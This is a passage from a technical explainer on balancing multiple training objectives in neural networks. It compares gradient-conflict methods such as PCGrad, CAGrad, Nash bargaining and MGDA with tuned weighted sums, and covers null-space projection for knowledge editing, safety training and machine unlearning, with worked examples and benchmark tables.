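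The main convergence theorem for PCGrad covers two targets with convex (bowl-shaped) losses, and appendices extend the analysis. Let $L$ be the same kind of curvature limit as before, but for the summed loss. With a step size of at most $1/L$, PCGrad either reaches the minimum of the summed loss or stalls where the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. A second theorem gives conditions under which one PCGrad step lowers the summed loss at least as much as an ordinary step. These conditions require a step size of at least $2/L$, so the two guarantees never apply to the same training run.

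With three targets, the order of projection matters. Suppose that A and C have gradients of length 10, B has a gradient of length 1, and every pair has a cosine of $-0.4$. The three gradients are linearly independent, so a common descent step exists. If PCGrad projects A's gradient against B first and C second, the second projection brings back a conflict with B. The same can happen to C's gradient. Adding up the three projected gradients gives these results for B:

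| Gradients projected against B last | Probability | Progress on B |
|---|---|---|
| Both A's and C's | 25% | 0.62 |
| Only one of them | 50% | −1.62 |
| Neither | 25% | −3.86 |

B's loss therefore rises three times out of four, even though some step would have improved all three targets. PCGrad also needs $K$ gradients and up to $K(K-1)$ projections per step, or up to 1,406 projections for 38 targets.

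### CAGrad: staying near the average

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, start from the average gradient $g_0$ and search nearby for the update with the best worst-case progress:

$$\max_d \; \min_i \; g_i \cdot d \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|d - g_0\| \le c\,\|g_0\| .$$

The developer chooses the constant $c$. At $c = 0$ the update is the plain average, and as $c$ grows without limit, the update's direction approaches MGDA's.

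In the example, $c = 0.5$ gives the update $(-0.14, 4)$, which still raises the first loss slightly. At $c = 0.6$ the update is $(0.33, 4)$, and both losses fall. So CAGrad is better for the worst-off target than the average is, but it improves every target only if $c$ is large enough for the given gradients.

In return, the developer knows where training is heading. MGDA and PCGrad can stop at any of many Pareto-stationary points, depending on where training began. Liu and colleagues prove that CAGrad with $c$ below 1 and a small step size $\alpha$ approaches a stationary point of the average loss $L_0$. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the average loss at the start and the lowest possible average loss. However long training runs, the squared lengths of the average gradient at all the steps add up to no more than

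$$\frac{2\Delta}{\alpha\,(1 - c^2)} .$$ Compared with plain averaging, the bound is 1.6 times as large at $c = 0.6$ and 5.3 times as large at $c = 0.9$. A larger $c$ therefore gives more protection to weak targets but a weaker guarantee of speed.

CAGrad normally needs one backward pass for each of the $K$ targets, followed by a small optimisation over $K$ weights. Liu and colleagues suggest a faster version that computes separate gradients for only a few randomly chosen targets and treats the rest as one combined target. With 38 targets and a sample of four, that takes about five backward passes. The guarantee for the average loss still holds, but the step doesn't individually protect targets outside the sample.

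### Nash bargaining

Economists describe a bargaining problem by the set of possible agreements and a *disagreement point*, which is what each player gets if there is no agreement, as *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) explains. The general solution in *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) is the agreement that maximises

$$\sum_i p_i \log(u_i - d_i),$$

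where $u_i$ is player $i$'s utility, $d_i$ is that player's disagreement outcome and $p_i$ is the priority given to the player. John Nash's original solution from 1950 gives every player the same priority.

*Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* applies this to training. The tasks are the players, an agreement is an update of limited length, and a task's utility is its progress. Without an agreement there is no update, so every disagreement outcome is zero. The problem becomes

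$$\max_d \sum_i \log(g_i \cdot d) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|d\| \le \varepsilon .$$

At the solution, the only way to increase the objective is to make $d$ longer. The gradient of the objective, $\sum_i g_i / (g_i \cdot d)$, must therefore point in the same direction as $d$. Up to overall length, this means that $d = \sum_i \alpha_i g_i$, where the weights satisfy

$$g_i \cdot \sum_j \alpha_j\, g_j = \frac{1}{\alpha_i} \quad \text{for every } i .$$

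In the example, the weights are about 1.58 and 0.158. The update is $(0.63, 1.26)$, with progress of 0.63 on target 1 and 6.3 on target 2. If the developer multiplies one loss by 10, its weight becomes ten times smaller and the update stays the same, whereas MGDA's update can change.

The logarithm rules out zero or negative progress, so every target improves as long as a common descent step exists. Each step again requires $K$ gradients, and the algorithm must also solve $K$ equations together. Near a stationary point, the weights can become large and amplify sampling error. If $K$ gradients have length 1 and every pair has cosine $c$, each weight is $1/\sqrt{1 + (K-1)c}$. This is 1 for perpendicular gradients, but 10 for 100 targets with a cosine of $-0.01$, which also multiplies the sampling error in each gradient by 10.

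### Different steps from the same gradients

The last two columns of this table show progress on each target in the example, as a share of the fastest possible progress on that target for a step of the same length.

| Method | Weight on target 1 | Update | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 50% | (−2.5, 4) | −53% | 100% |
| PCGrad | 87% | (0.64, 8.48) | 8% | 75% |
| CAGrad, $c = 0.6$ | 87% | (0.33, 4) | 8% | 75% |
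| Nash bargaining | 91% | (0.63, 1.26) | 45% | 45% |
| MGDA | 94% | (0.57, 0.50) | 75% | 8% |

All four gradient methods improve both targets, but they divide the gains very differently. PCGrad favours the target with the longer gradient, while MGDA holds that target back to equalise the raw fall in the two losses. Nash bargaining equalises relative progress in this two-target case. Which division is right can't be determined from the geometry. If target 1 is child safety and target 2 is spam, the developer has a view about that, but the standard versions of these methods don't take it into account.

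Every row is also a weighted sum. A developer who fixed the weight on target 1 at 91% would take the same step as Nash bargaining, with one backward pass instead of two. Recomputing the weights is worthwhile only if the best weights change a lot during training, or if finding good fixed weights takes too much compute.

### The 2022 challenge

The papers that introduced these methods reported clear gains over the plain sum. Yu and colleagues, for example, reported an improvement of more than 30 percentage points in multi-task reinforcement learning. In 2022, two research groups repeated such comparisons and tuned the plain sum more carefully.

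Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, gave every task a weight of 1 and didn't tune the weights at all. They compared this with MGDA, PCGrad and three other methods on:

- Multi-MNIST, which has two overlapping digits to classify
- CelebA, which has 40 yes-or-no attributes of celebrity photographs
- Cityscapes, which has street scenes to interpret
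- Meta-World, which has sets of 10 and 50 robot tasks

Kurin and colleagues combined the plain sum with standard techniques from single-task training, such as dropout (switching off random parts of the network), a penalty on large weights, and early stopping. They chose models on validation data and reported results on separate test data, a precaution several earlier papers had skipped.

No method consistently beat the plain sum. On the 50 robot tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. PCGrad also took about 35 times as long as the plain sum on CelebA. One run on the robot tasks took roughly 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA.

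Kurin and colleagues suggest that the gradient methods had looked better partly because they reduce overfitting. MGDA can stop at any Pareto-stationary point, so it often stops before it has fully minimised the training losses. With more than two tasks, the random order in which PCGrad handles them amounts to randomly changing their weights, and such noise can also limit overfitting. When they removed dropout and the weight penalty on CelebA, the plain sum overfitted sooner than the gradient methods, but with early stopping it matched them.

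Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, varied the weights instead. They trained small models, each translating English into two languages, with nine weightings and six learning rates, or 54 models per language pair. They chose a small network to make the languages compete and give the gradient methods a better chance. For French with Chinese and French with German, every gradient method gave results on the same trade-off curve as the weighted sums.

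Xin and colleagues also recorded the weights that PCGrad, MGDA and two other methods used during training. In most runs these barely changed, so the methods behaved much like weighted sums with fixed weights. This weakens the main reason for recomputing the weights.

Training on French with Romanian was more interesting because there were 41 million French examples and only 610,000 Romanian ones. A 30/70 weighting gave the best test results for both languages. The gradient methods used nearly equal weights and did significantly worse.

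Computing separate gradients cut the training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. A network four times as deep, trained with a weighted sum, ran at about that slower speed and was better at both languages.

On CelebA, the choice of learning rate mattered far more than the choice of method. Published error rates for MGDA on that benchmark ranged from 8.25% to 10.82%, a wider gap than Xin and colleagues found between methods in their own tests. Many of the earlier gains may therefore have come from badly tuned baselines.

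The two groups disagree about how much the weights matter. On Cityscapes, Kurin and colleagues found equal weights good enough, although one loss was about ten times as large as the other. Xin and colleagues found that most of the best models were trained with less than 20% of the weight on the larger loss.

Xin and colleagues' evidence for tuning the weights comes from problems with two tasks. For the 40 tasks of CelebA, they instead varied the learning rate and the weight penalty, and they acknowledge that a grid search over task weights would take too much computation. Trying just three relative weights per target gives 9 combinations for two targets, 59,049 for ten and more than $10^{18}$ for 38. Some choice of weights may well give a solution as good as any gradient method's, but a developer with many targets may have no practical way to find it.

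### Trade-offs that no weighted sum finds

Xin and colleagues note that if all the losses are convex, every Pareto-optimal solution can be reached by minimizing a weighted sum with the right weights. No algorithm can then beat a well-chosen weighted sum. Neural network losses aren't convex, so a weighted sum may miss some good solutions whatever its weights.

Suppose a developer can reach three models, with losses of $(1, 9)$, $(9, 1)$ and $(6, 6)$ on two targets. All three are Pareto optimal. If the first loss has weight $w$ and the second has weight $1 - w$, the weighted sums are $9 - 8w$, $1 + 8w$ and 6. At least one of the first two sums is always 5 or less, so no choice of $w$ selects the balanced model. As the developer gradually changes the weights, the model with the lowest sum switches abruptly from one extreme to the other.

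The *Chebyshev* method minimises the largest weighted loss, $\max_i w_i L_i$, instead of the sum. With both weights set to 1, the three models score 9, 9 and 6, so the method picks the balanced model, which has the lowest score. MGDA and Nash bargaining could also stop at such a model, but only if training happened to reach it. CAGrad with $c$ below 1 moves toward the same kind of point as the plain average, so it doesn't help here.

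It is less clear that this matters in practice. Xin and colleagues' networks weren't convex either, and the gradient methods found nothing beyond the weighted sums' curve. Celik, Raimundo and Valera (2026) test this more directly in *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation*, where they compare training their method, MOSEL, with a weighted sum and with a smoothed Chebyshev loss. On four datasets where predicting accurately conflicts with treating groups equally, they measured how much of the range between the worst and the ideal losses each set of solutions covered. The weighted sum covered more on two datasets (0.94 against 0.82, and 0.95 against 0.90). The Chebyshev loss was ahead by only about 0.01 on the other two, which is within the variation between runs. If weighted sums couldn't reach important solutions, the Chebyshev loss should have had a clearer advantage.

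### Finding good weights cheaply

If good fixed weights exist, gradient measurements may help find them. In *AutoScale*, Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) trained networks with many different fixed weights and found that, in the successful runs, the weighted gradients had similar lengths, the losses had similar sizes, and the *condition number* was low. The condition number is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the matrix of weighted gradients. A high ratio means that the gradients differ greatly in length or are nearly linearly dependent. In the running example, the condition number is 12.5 with equal weights. Weights of 10 to 1 reduce it to 2 and produce the same direction as Nash bargaining.

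AutoScale spends the first 20% of training measuring gradients. Every 50 steps, it chooses the loss weights that would have given the best value of one gradient measure, such as the lowest condition number. It then averages the last ten sets and keeps that average fixed for the remaining 80% of training, which no longer needs the extra computation for separate gradients.

The next table shows the average drop in performance compared with a separate network for each task. Negative numbers are improvements.

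| Method | NuScenes (2 tasks) | CityScapes (3 tasks) | NYUv2 (3 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.1% | 10.6% | 1.0% |
| Best of 20 fixed weightings | −0.4% | −1.4% | −6.7% |
| MGDA | 5.6% | 22.9% | 0.1% |
| PCGrad | 4.4% | 10.1% | −1.0% |
| FairGrad | 0.7% | 0.7% | −6.4% |
| AutoScale, condition number | −0.4% | 0.0% | −5.7% |

These results support Xin and colleagues' claim that the choice of weights matters. The best fixed weights were far better than equal ones on CityScapes and NYUv2, and they beat every gradient method on all three datasets. The comparison somewhat overstates their advantage, because the best of 20 runs is partly the result of luck. FairGrad, a newer gradient method, came close on NYUv2, so gradient methods don't all perform as poorly as MGDA and PCGrad. AutoScale also avoids a long search for weights. One NuScenes run in the table took 156 hours, so trying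 20 weightings took about 3,100 hours.

Chen, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *SIMS*, address a narrower problem, which is that the choice of units can decide which loss dominates. They score a model $\theta$ by the largest proportional improvement that some other model $\theta'$ could make on all losses at once:

$$\bar u(\theta) = \sup_{\theta'} \min_i \big( \ln L_i(\theta) - \ln L_i(\theta') \big).$$

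Suppose a model has losses of 4 and 0.2, and the best alternative has losses of 2 and 0.05. The first loss falls by a factor of 2 and the second by a factor of 4, and the score is the logarithm of the smaller factor, $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. A score of zero means that no other model is better on every loss. Multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't change the score, because the constant cancels, and Chen and colleagues prove that only a logarithm has this property in their formula.

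Computing the score exactly would require searching over all possible models. SIMS instead trains a second copy of the adjustable parameters to serve as $\theta'$ and replaces the minimum with a smooth approximation. The weights depend only on the losses, so each copy needs one backward pass per step, regardless of $K$.

In tests with a pretrained vision model, SIMS improved on an older baseline by 30.8% on CityScapes, compared with 19.6% for equal weights. Two other methods that correct for the size of the losses reached 30.0% and 30.3%, so most of the gain over equal weights came from correcting the scale. On NYUv2, the figures were 25.4% for SIMS and 22.3% for equal weights. Chen and colleagues didn't include tuned fixed weights, so the results don't resolve the 2022 challenge. The datasets had only two to four tasks.

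### Adding tasks on CelebA

Celik and colleagues' method, MOSEL, avoids choosing weights before training. It draws new random weights for each batch of data, feeds them into the upper part of the network as an extra input, and trains on the corresponding weighted loss. The lower part learns features that work for many weightings, while the upper part, which learns more slowly, adjusts the output to the current weights. The developer can then enter any weights and get a model for that trade-off without retraining. Celik and colleagues prove that exact solutions of their training problem are Pareto stationary.

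MOSEL needs only one backward pass per step because each step uses a single weighted loss. On CelebA, it added 672 parameters to a network of 17.5 million and took as long to train as equal weighting. MGDA took three times as long and Nash bargaining 2.4 times.

They then gradually increased the number of CelebA attributes that one network had to predict. When the attributes often appeared together in photographs, the network's advantage over separate single-task networks grew consistently as they added more. When the attributes rarely appeared together, the gains were smaller, and some tasks did worse than they had alone, though most still did better. Training time stayed roughly constant in both cases.

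This shows that adding tasks doesn't have to make a shared network worse. But learning to recognise one facial attribute can help with recognising another, and Celik and colleagues describe such tasks as only weakly conflicting. The test also compared MOSEL only with single-task networks, so a plain weighted sum might have scaled just as well.

Choosing the final weights also became harder. The researchers evaluated the solution whose losses were closest to zero overall. This rule favours tasks with large losses, and they attribute some of the declines to it. A developer with 38 refusal categories would still have to set 38 weights, but after training, so each attempt would take a new evaluation instead of a new training run.

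## Treating many targets as one subspace

MGDA, PCGrad and the other gradient methods keep a separate gradient for every target. A subspace formulation merges the targets' directions and acts on all of them at once. ScaPre uses this approach for concepts in image generators, and ORBIT uses it to steer several behaviours. Other researchers use a subspace of refusal directions to reduce over-refusal. Engineers also use subspaces to mark what an update must not change.

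### Building the subspace

Suppose that each of $K$ targets has a direction $c_i$ of length 1 in a space of $d$ dimensions. The directions may come from gradients, weight changes or differences between average activations. An engineer stacks them as the columns of a matrix $C$ and takes its singular value decomposition:

$$C = U \Sigma V^\top .$$

The columns of $U$ are the perpendicular axes, and the squared singular values in $\Sigma$ give the squared length that each one captures. The engineer keeps the first $k$ columns, $U_k, with $k$ large enough to capture a chosen share of the total squared length, such as 95%. The matrix $P = U_k U_k^\top$ projects any vector onto the joint subspace. Replacing an activation $x$ with $x - Px$ removes all the kept axes at once. Replacing a layer's weights $W$ with $W(I - P)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, removes the effect of the part of the layer's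 input that lies in the subspace.

Moderate similarity between targets shrinks the subspace only slightly. If every pair of 20 target directions has a cosine of 0.5, the first axis captures 52.5% of their total squared length and each of the other 19 captures 2.5%, so reaching 95% takes 18 axes. Removing only the first axis would leave each direction with 69% of its length.

The cut-off can also drop a target entirely. Suppose 19 targets share one direction and the twentieth is perpendicular to it. The first axis alone captures 95% of the total, so an engineer with a 95% threshold keeps only that axis, and the operation leaves the twentieth target untouched. Checking the captured share $\|Pc_i\|^2$ for each target separately would reveal the problem.

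### Joint and successive projection

Projecting out the directions one after another, rather than as one subspace, brought back part of a removed target in the earlier three-dimensional example. How much comes back depends on the cosine between the directions. Suppose two targets have unit directions $c_1$ and $c_2$ with a cosine of 0.5, and an activation $x$ has a component of 1 along each. Projecting out $c_2$ leaves 0 along $c_2$ and 0.5 along $c_1$. Projecting out $c_1$ then subtracts $0.5\,c_1$, which has a component of 0.25 along $c_2$. The result has a component of $-0.25$ along $c_2$, a quarter of the original size with the opposite sign.

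Successive projection can also add a component along a target direction where $x$ had none. If $x$ starts with 1 along $c_1$ and 0 along $c_2$, the same two steps leave it with $-0.5$ along $c_2$.

A joint projection solves for both amounts together. In general it subtracts

$$C\,(C^\top C)^{-1} C^\top x ,$$

which in the first example is $\tfrac{2}{3}c_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}c_2$. The component along $c_1$ falls by $\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3} = 1$, and so does the component along $c_2$, so both end at zero. The order of the targets no longer matters. An engineer can get the same result by first making the directions perpendicular to one another, with a standard procedure called *QR decomposition*, and then projecting them out in turn.

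Repeating the successive projections also works eventually. Each further round multiplies what is left by the squared cosine between the targets, so at a cosine of 0.5 a quarter remains after each round. At 0.9, it takes 22 further rounds to get below 1% of the initial remainder. Successive projection is therefore slowest when the targets are very similar.

For such targets, though, an exact joint projection removes more than it needs to. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ have a cosine of 0.99, their span includes the direction of their difference, which accounts for only 0.5% of each target's squared length. The exact projection erases everything the model represents along that direction. Truncating the decomposition preserves that information but leaves a trace of each target.

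### Updates that leave retained inputs unchanged

To protect general ability, an engineer can build the subspace from retained inputs and keep updates out of it. Consider a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, and let the columns of $K$ be the inputs that reach the layer when the model processes retained text. (Here $K$ is a matrix, not the number of targets.) An update $D$ changes the layer's outputs on those inputs to

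$$(W + D)K = WK + DK .$$

If $DK = 0$, the outputs do not change. The engineer can turn any proposed update $G$ into one that satisfies this condition by computing $D = G(I - P_K)$, where $P_K$ projects onto the span of the retained inputs.

The matrix $K$ has a column for every word or word fragment of retained text, possibly millions. Engineers avoid storing it by working with $KK^\top$, which has only $d$ rows and columns. The condition $DKK^\top = 0$ is equivalent to $DK = 0$, because if $DKK^\top = 0$ then $DKK^\top D^\top = 0$, and the diagonal entries of that matrix sum to $\|DK\|^2$, which must therefore be zero.

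Unlike protection based on gradients, this protection doesn't depend on the size of the step. It also carries over from layer to layer, because if the first altered layer gives the same outputs on the retained text, the next layer receives the same inputs, and so on to the end of the model.

### How much room is left

The condition $DK = 0$ makes every row of $D$ perpendicular to every retained input. If the retained inputs span $r$ dimensions, each row must lie in the remaining $d - r$ dimensions. The engineer can change the layer's behaviour only along those input directions.

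For example, a layer with width $d = 4096$ and a retained rank of $r = 3600$ has 496 free directions. That is enough for 62 targets if each needs eight directions of its own, or 123 if all the targets share four of their eight, because the shared four count only once. But the layer can't respond independently to targets along the directions they share, so sharing helps only if the targets call for the same change, such as a refusal.

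A target's inputs must also have a component in the free directions. If an input that should trigger a refusal lies entirely inside the retained span, no permitted update can change the layer's response to it. If 10% of the input's length lies outside the span, the update must be ten times as large to have the same effect as on an input entirely outside it. That larger update also affects any other input that has a component in the free directions and was not in the retained sample.

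Handling requests one after another leaves fewer directions for later updates, because the engineer has to protect each finished target from them. *ManiEdit* (2026) applies such protection to *knowledge editing*, which changes individual facts or passages in a trained model. It steers each new update away from the inputs of all earlier edits. In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 500 edits produced 1,427 input vectors, which occupied at most 7.5% of the layer's 18,944 input dimensions. At that rate, about 6,600 edits could fill the space even if the engineer protected nothing else.

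### When the null space is only approximate

In practice the null space is usually empty. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, point out that $KK^\top$ typically has full rank, so the only update that satisfies $DK = 0$ exactly is no update at all. Engineers therefore treat small singular values as zero. AlphaEdit, the best-known null-space method for knowledge editing, uses a threshold of 0.02. If an update uses only directions whose singular values in $KK^\top$ are below $\varepsilon$, then

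$$\|DK\| \le \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\|D\| ,$$

so at this threshold the unwanted change can be up to 14% of the size of the update. The rank $r$ in the count above is thus partly the engineer's choice. A higher threshold frees more directions but lets more damage through.

Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B one at a time and found that AlphaEdit's leakage grew steadily, often exceeding that of MEMIT, an older method that only penalises changes to retained outputs. Their own method, BetaEdit, restores such a penalty while keeping the projection, adds earlier edits to the protected set, and recomputes the null space every 1,000 edits. The next table shows how often the edited models gave the new answer on CounterFact, a benchmark of invented facts.

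| Model | Method | 300 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 97.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | BetaEdit | 96.8% | 89.0% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | AlphaEdit | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | BetaEdit | 98.0% | 90.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-J-6B | AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 95.9% | 82.6% |
| GPT-J-6B | BetaEdit | 98.8% | 96.6% | 86.0% |

A developer who tested only a few hundred edits could not have predicted the collapse from these numbers. The method with a theoretical guarantee failed before MEMIT, which has none and still reached 87.1% on Llama-3-8B after 5,000 edits. BetaEdit avoided the collapse, but the share of unrelated facts that Llama-3-8B answered correctly still fell from about 22% before editing to 10% after 10,000 edits.

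The repair also depends on the edits having different inputs. The methods in the table attach each edit to the subject of a sentence, such as a person's name, which differs from one edit to the next. When Liu and colleagues attached the edits to the last word of the prompt instead, protecting earlier edits helped much less. That word is often "is", so many edits required different outputs from nearly the same input. On Llama-3-8B, success was 54.7% after 300 last-word edits and zero after 2,000, compared with 95.6% after 2,000 subject edits.

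The retained sample is another source of error. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that a null space estimated from a finite sample is only approximate. A larger sample doesn't solve the problem if it is the wrong kind of text. In *Moir*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) investigated why edited models keep their encyclopedic knowledge but lose mathematics and programming. Editing methods usually estimate the protected subspace from Wikipedia text, which rarely activates the directions a model uses for calculation or code, so the projection leaves those directions unprotected.

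Kwon and colleagues had the model generate its own sample instead, starting each text from one random word or word fragment. This took about two hours per model. After 20,000 null-space edits, Qwen3-8B answered 79.9% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark, compared with 10.9% when the sample came from Wikipedia. The editing method was the same, so the difference came from what the sample covered.

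### Safety training in a null space

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same projection to train refusals. Its method, NSPO, records each layer's inputs on 1,000 examples of common-sense, mathematics and programming tasks, decomposes $KK^\top$, and keeps only the directions with eigenvalues of at most 0.0005. During reinforcement learning, another model scores each answer for safety, and NSPO projects every safety gradient onto the kept directions before updating the weights.

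Let $G$ be the safety gradient and let the columns of $\hat U$ be the free directions. The projected gradient is $G\hat U\hat U^\top$, and its dot product with the original is

$$\langle G,\; G\hat U\hat U^\top \rangle = \|G\hat U\|^2 \ge 0 .$$

Projection therefore never turns a small safety step into a harmful one. But if the whole gradient lies in the span of the protected directions, projection reduces the step to zero, so whether safety improves has to be tested experimentally.

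Niu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 11,000 safety prompts, 40% of the available data, while the rival methods used all of it. They tested the trained models on seven safety and seven capability benchmarks. The table below shows the Qwen model's results on four of these benchmarks. The first two columns give the share of harmful answers, and the last two give accuracy in mathematics. W-DOOR combines refusal training with unlearning of harmful answers, and BFPO trains on human preferences for both helpfulness and safety.

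| Method | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.8% | 41.9% | 81.7% | 74.8% |
| W-DOOR | 0.5% | 15.0% | 57.9% | 37.2% |
| BFPO | 11.3% | 34.3% | 83.9% | 74.6% |
| NSPO | 0.5% | 19.5% | 82.0% | 75.1% |

W-DOOR improved safety but removed a large part of the model's mathematical ability, and BFPO lost much of the safety, while NSPO kept nearly all of both. The Llama model lost a little more, including three percentage points on an instruction-following test.

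A comparison within the same training method supports the view that the projection is responsible. Without a constraint, reinforcement learning made the models safe but damaged their general abilities. The usual remedy is to penalise the model when its output probabilities move away from the original model's. This preserved the abilities but severely weakened the safety training. The penalty pulls every answer back towards the original, including the harmful ones, whereas the projection restricts the model's behaviour only on retained inputs.

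Niu and colleagues also ran into the rank limit. When they increased the retained sample from 500 to 2,000 examples, general ability improved and safety got worse, which they attribute to the smaller null space. Raising the eigenvalue threshold improved safety and reduced ability. So even a single combined safety objective was limited by the space the retained inputs took up. SORRY-Bench covers 44 categories of risk, but NSPO training used a single safety score for all kinds of harm. The experiment shows that the sum of many refusal targets can fit into a null space, but gives little evidence about conflicts among the targets within it. None of the 14 benchmarks measures over-refusal.

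### Protecting examples one by one

The same idea works with gradients in place of layer inputs. *Go Beyond Your Means* (Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues, 2025) introduced OrthoGrad, a removal method for developers who have only a small part of the original training data. At each step, OrthoGrad computes one gradient for a batch of forget examples and a separate gradient for every example in a retain batch. It uses QR decomposition to turn the retain gradients into perpendicular axes, then performs a joint projection by subtracting the forget gradient's component along each axis. The full method then adds some ordinary training on the retain batch.

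Many earlier methods use only the average retain gradient, which hides conflicts between examples. Suppose two retained examples have gradients $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Their average is $(0, 1)$. A step along the first axis is perpendicular to this average, so it leaves the average loss unchanged, but it raises one example's loss by as much as it lowers the other's. Projecting against both gradients rules out this step.

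Shamsian and colleagues tested this on the speech recogniser Whisper-Tiny, aiming to make it stop transcribing one speaker. They repeated the experiment for five speakers. The error rates below are the percentage of words transcribed wrongly, so they should be high for the forgotten speaker and low for everyone else.

| Version | Forgotten speaker, new recordings | Other speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Average gradient | 64.3% | 29.4% ± 14.1 |
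| Per-example gradients | 96.4% | 26.9% ± 0.6 |
| Average gradient, adapter only | 63.3% | 41.2% ± 25.7 |
| Per-example gradients, adapter only | 81.2% | 16.4% ± 0.3 |
| Full OrthoGrad | 98.5% | 14.0% ± 0.6 |

The original error rate for other speakers was 11.1%. When all weights could change, protecting individual examples improved the average error rate only slightly but made the outcome far more predictable. With the average gradient, some speakers were easy to remove, but removing others badly damaged the recogniser. The large improvement came from combining the projection with an adapter, which confines the update to fewer weights.

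OrthoGrad's advantage was less consistent on images. In one test, a vision model had to forget 5,000 random ImageNet images, with 10,000 others as the retain set. OrthoGrad lowered accuracy on the forgotten images to the 81% target and kept 78.2% accuracy on test images, compared with 81.1% for the original model and 75.5% for GDR-GMA, which projects against average gradients. When the task was to forget an entire class, a method that weakens the parameters most important to that class did slightly better than OrthoGrad in about half the time.

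OrthoGrad is much less likely than null-space updates to run out of free directions, because it preserves only each retained example's loss, whereas a null-space update preserves a layer's entire output. With $d$ trainable parameters and $N$ retained examples, at least $d - N$ directions are free. The adapter in the vision experiment had 884,000 parameters, so even using all 10,000 retained pictures would have ruled out only about 1% of the directions. OrthoGrad's protection is correspondingly weaker. It holds only for small steps and for the examples in the current batch, and an example's loss can stay the same while the model's answers change.

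### Separate subspaces for separate tasks

A developer can assign each task its own subspace instead of merging directions. *Interference-Aware Multi-Task Unlearning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies vision models that perform several tasks on the same photograph. If a person withdraws consent for identification but not for action recognition, for example, the developer has to remove the photograph's influence on the first task and keep it for the second.

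Their method trains one adapter for all the tasks. The adapter has a small number of internal dimensions, $r$, and each task may update only an $s$-dimensional subspace of them. The columns of $U_t$ are the axes of task $t$'s subspace. During training, a penalty on $\|U_t^\top U_{t'}\|^2$ pushes the subspaces of any two tasks $t$ and $t'$ towards being perpendicular. This method also has a rank limit, since at most $r/s$ subspaces can be fully perpendicular. For example, with $r = 64$ and $s = 4$, a seventeenth task has to overlap with others.

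The method also removes the components of the forget gradient that lie along three retain gradients. One comes from untouched photographs and tasks, one from other photographs on the forgotten task, and one from the forgotten photographs on the remaining tasks. The method projects against these one at a time, so the result is guaranteed to be perpendicular only to the last gradient, as the two-target example showed. Projecting against all three jointly would take almost no extra compute.

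Huang and colleagues removed 10% of the training photographs from three-task models (NYUv2) and two-task models (PASCAL). They scored each method by its relative deviation from the ideal, which is a retrained model for what should be removed and the original model for everything else, so lower scores are better.

| Setting | Best rival | Separate subspaces |
|---|---|---|
| NYUv2, forget for all tasks | 28.6% | 22.0% |
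| NYUv2, forget for one task | 24.6% | 13.4% |
| PASCAL, forget for all tasks | 35.8% | 22.9% |
| PASCAL, forget for one task | 44.1% | 18.1% |

The relative gains were larger when only one task had to forget, which is where separate subspaces should help most. When Huang and colleagues switched off the task subspaces in a test on NYUv2, the score for forgetting on all tasks rose from 22.0% to 30.8%. Dropping the retained photographs for the forgotten task raised the score to 164.4%, so protecting retained data mattered much more than separating the tasks.

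The method's score also stayed between about 20% and 25% as the share of forgotten photographs rose from 10% to 50%, while SCRUB, another method, exceeded 200% in three of four settings. But this experiment increased the amount of data to forget and kept the number of tasks at three, so it doesn't show how well separate subspaces would work for 38 tasks.

### Conflict along single directions

Comparing whole gradients can miss where two objectives conflict. A layer's gradient is a matrix, and singular value decomposition splits it into components, each with an input direction $v_i$, an output direction $u_i$ and a strength $\sigma_i$. In *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*, Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examine these components for the sum of a forgetting gradient $G_f$ and a retaining gradient $G_r$. Training should lower both losses, so a negative cosine again means conflict.

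Along any one direction, the two gradients add up to the component's strength:

$$G_f v_i + G_r v_i = \sigma_i u_i .$$

If $\sigma_i$ is small although the vectors on the left are long, they must nearly cancel. Bai and colleagues show that when $\sigma_i$ is at most a fraction $\rho < 1/\sqrt{2}$ of the sum of the two vectors' lengths, their cosine is at most $2\rho^2 - 1$. For $\rho = 0.1$, this bound is $-0.98$, or almost perfect opposition. A weak component therefore marks either a direction that has little effect on either objective or one on which the objectives conflict.

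The resulting method discards the weakest 30% of components at every step. It needs no separate gradients, so it can be added to existing unlearning methods. Bai and colleagues added it to SalUn, which ignores individual weights with little influence on the forget set, and compared the results with models retrained from scratch. The average gap from the retrained models over four measures fell from 1.21 to 1.10 percentage points when an image classifier had to forget 10% of CIFAR-10, and from 3.91 to 3.21 when it had to forget 50%. On the harder Tiny-ImageNet, the gap fell from 7.40 to 5.35, though test accuracy also dropped by two points.

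The benefit was clearest in image generation. When a small generator had to forget one CIFAR-10 class, the FID for the remaining classes was 15 to 16, compared with 20 to 21 for SalUn, and forgetting was at least as complete. The improvement was not consistent for Llama-2-7B on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors. The average of forgetting and retained utility rose from 0.820 to 0.854 when the model had to forget 1% of the data, but fell from 0.839 to 0.834 at 5%.

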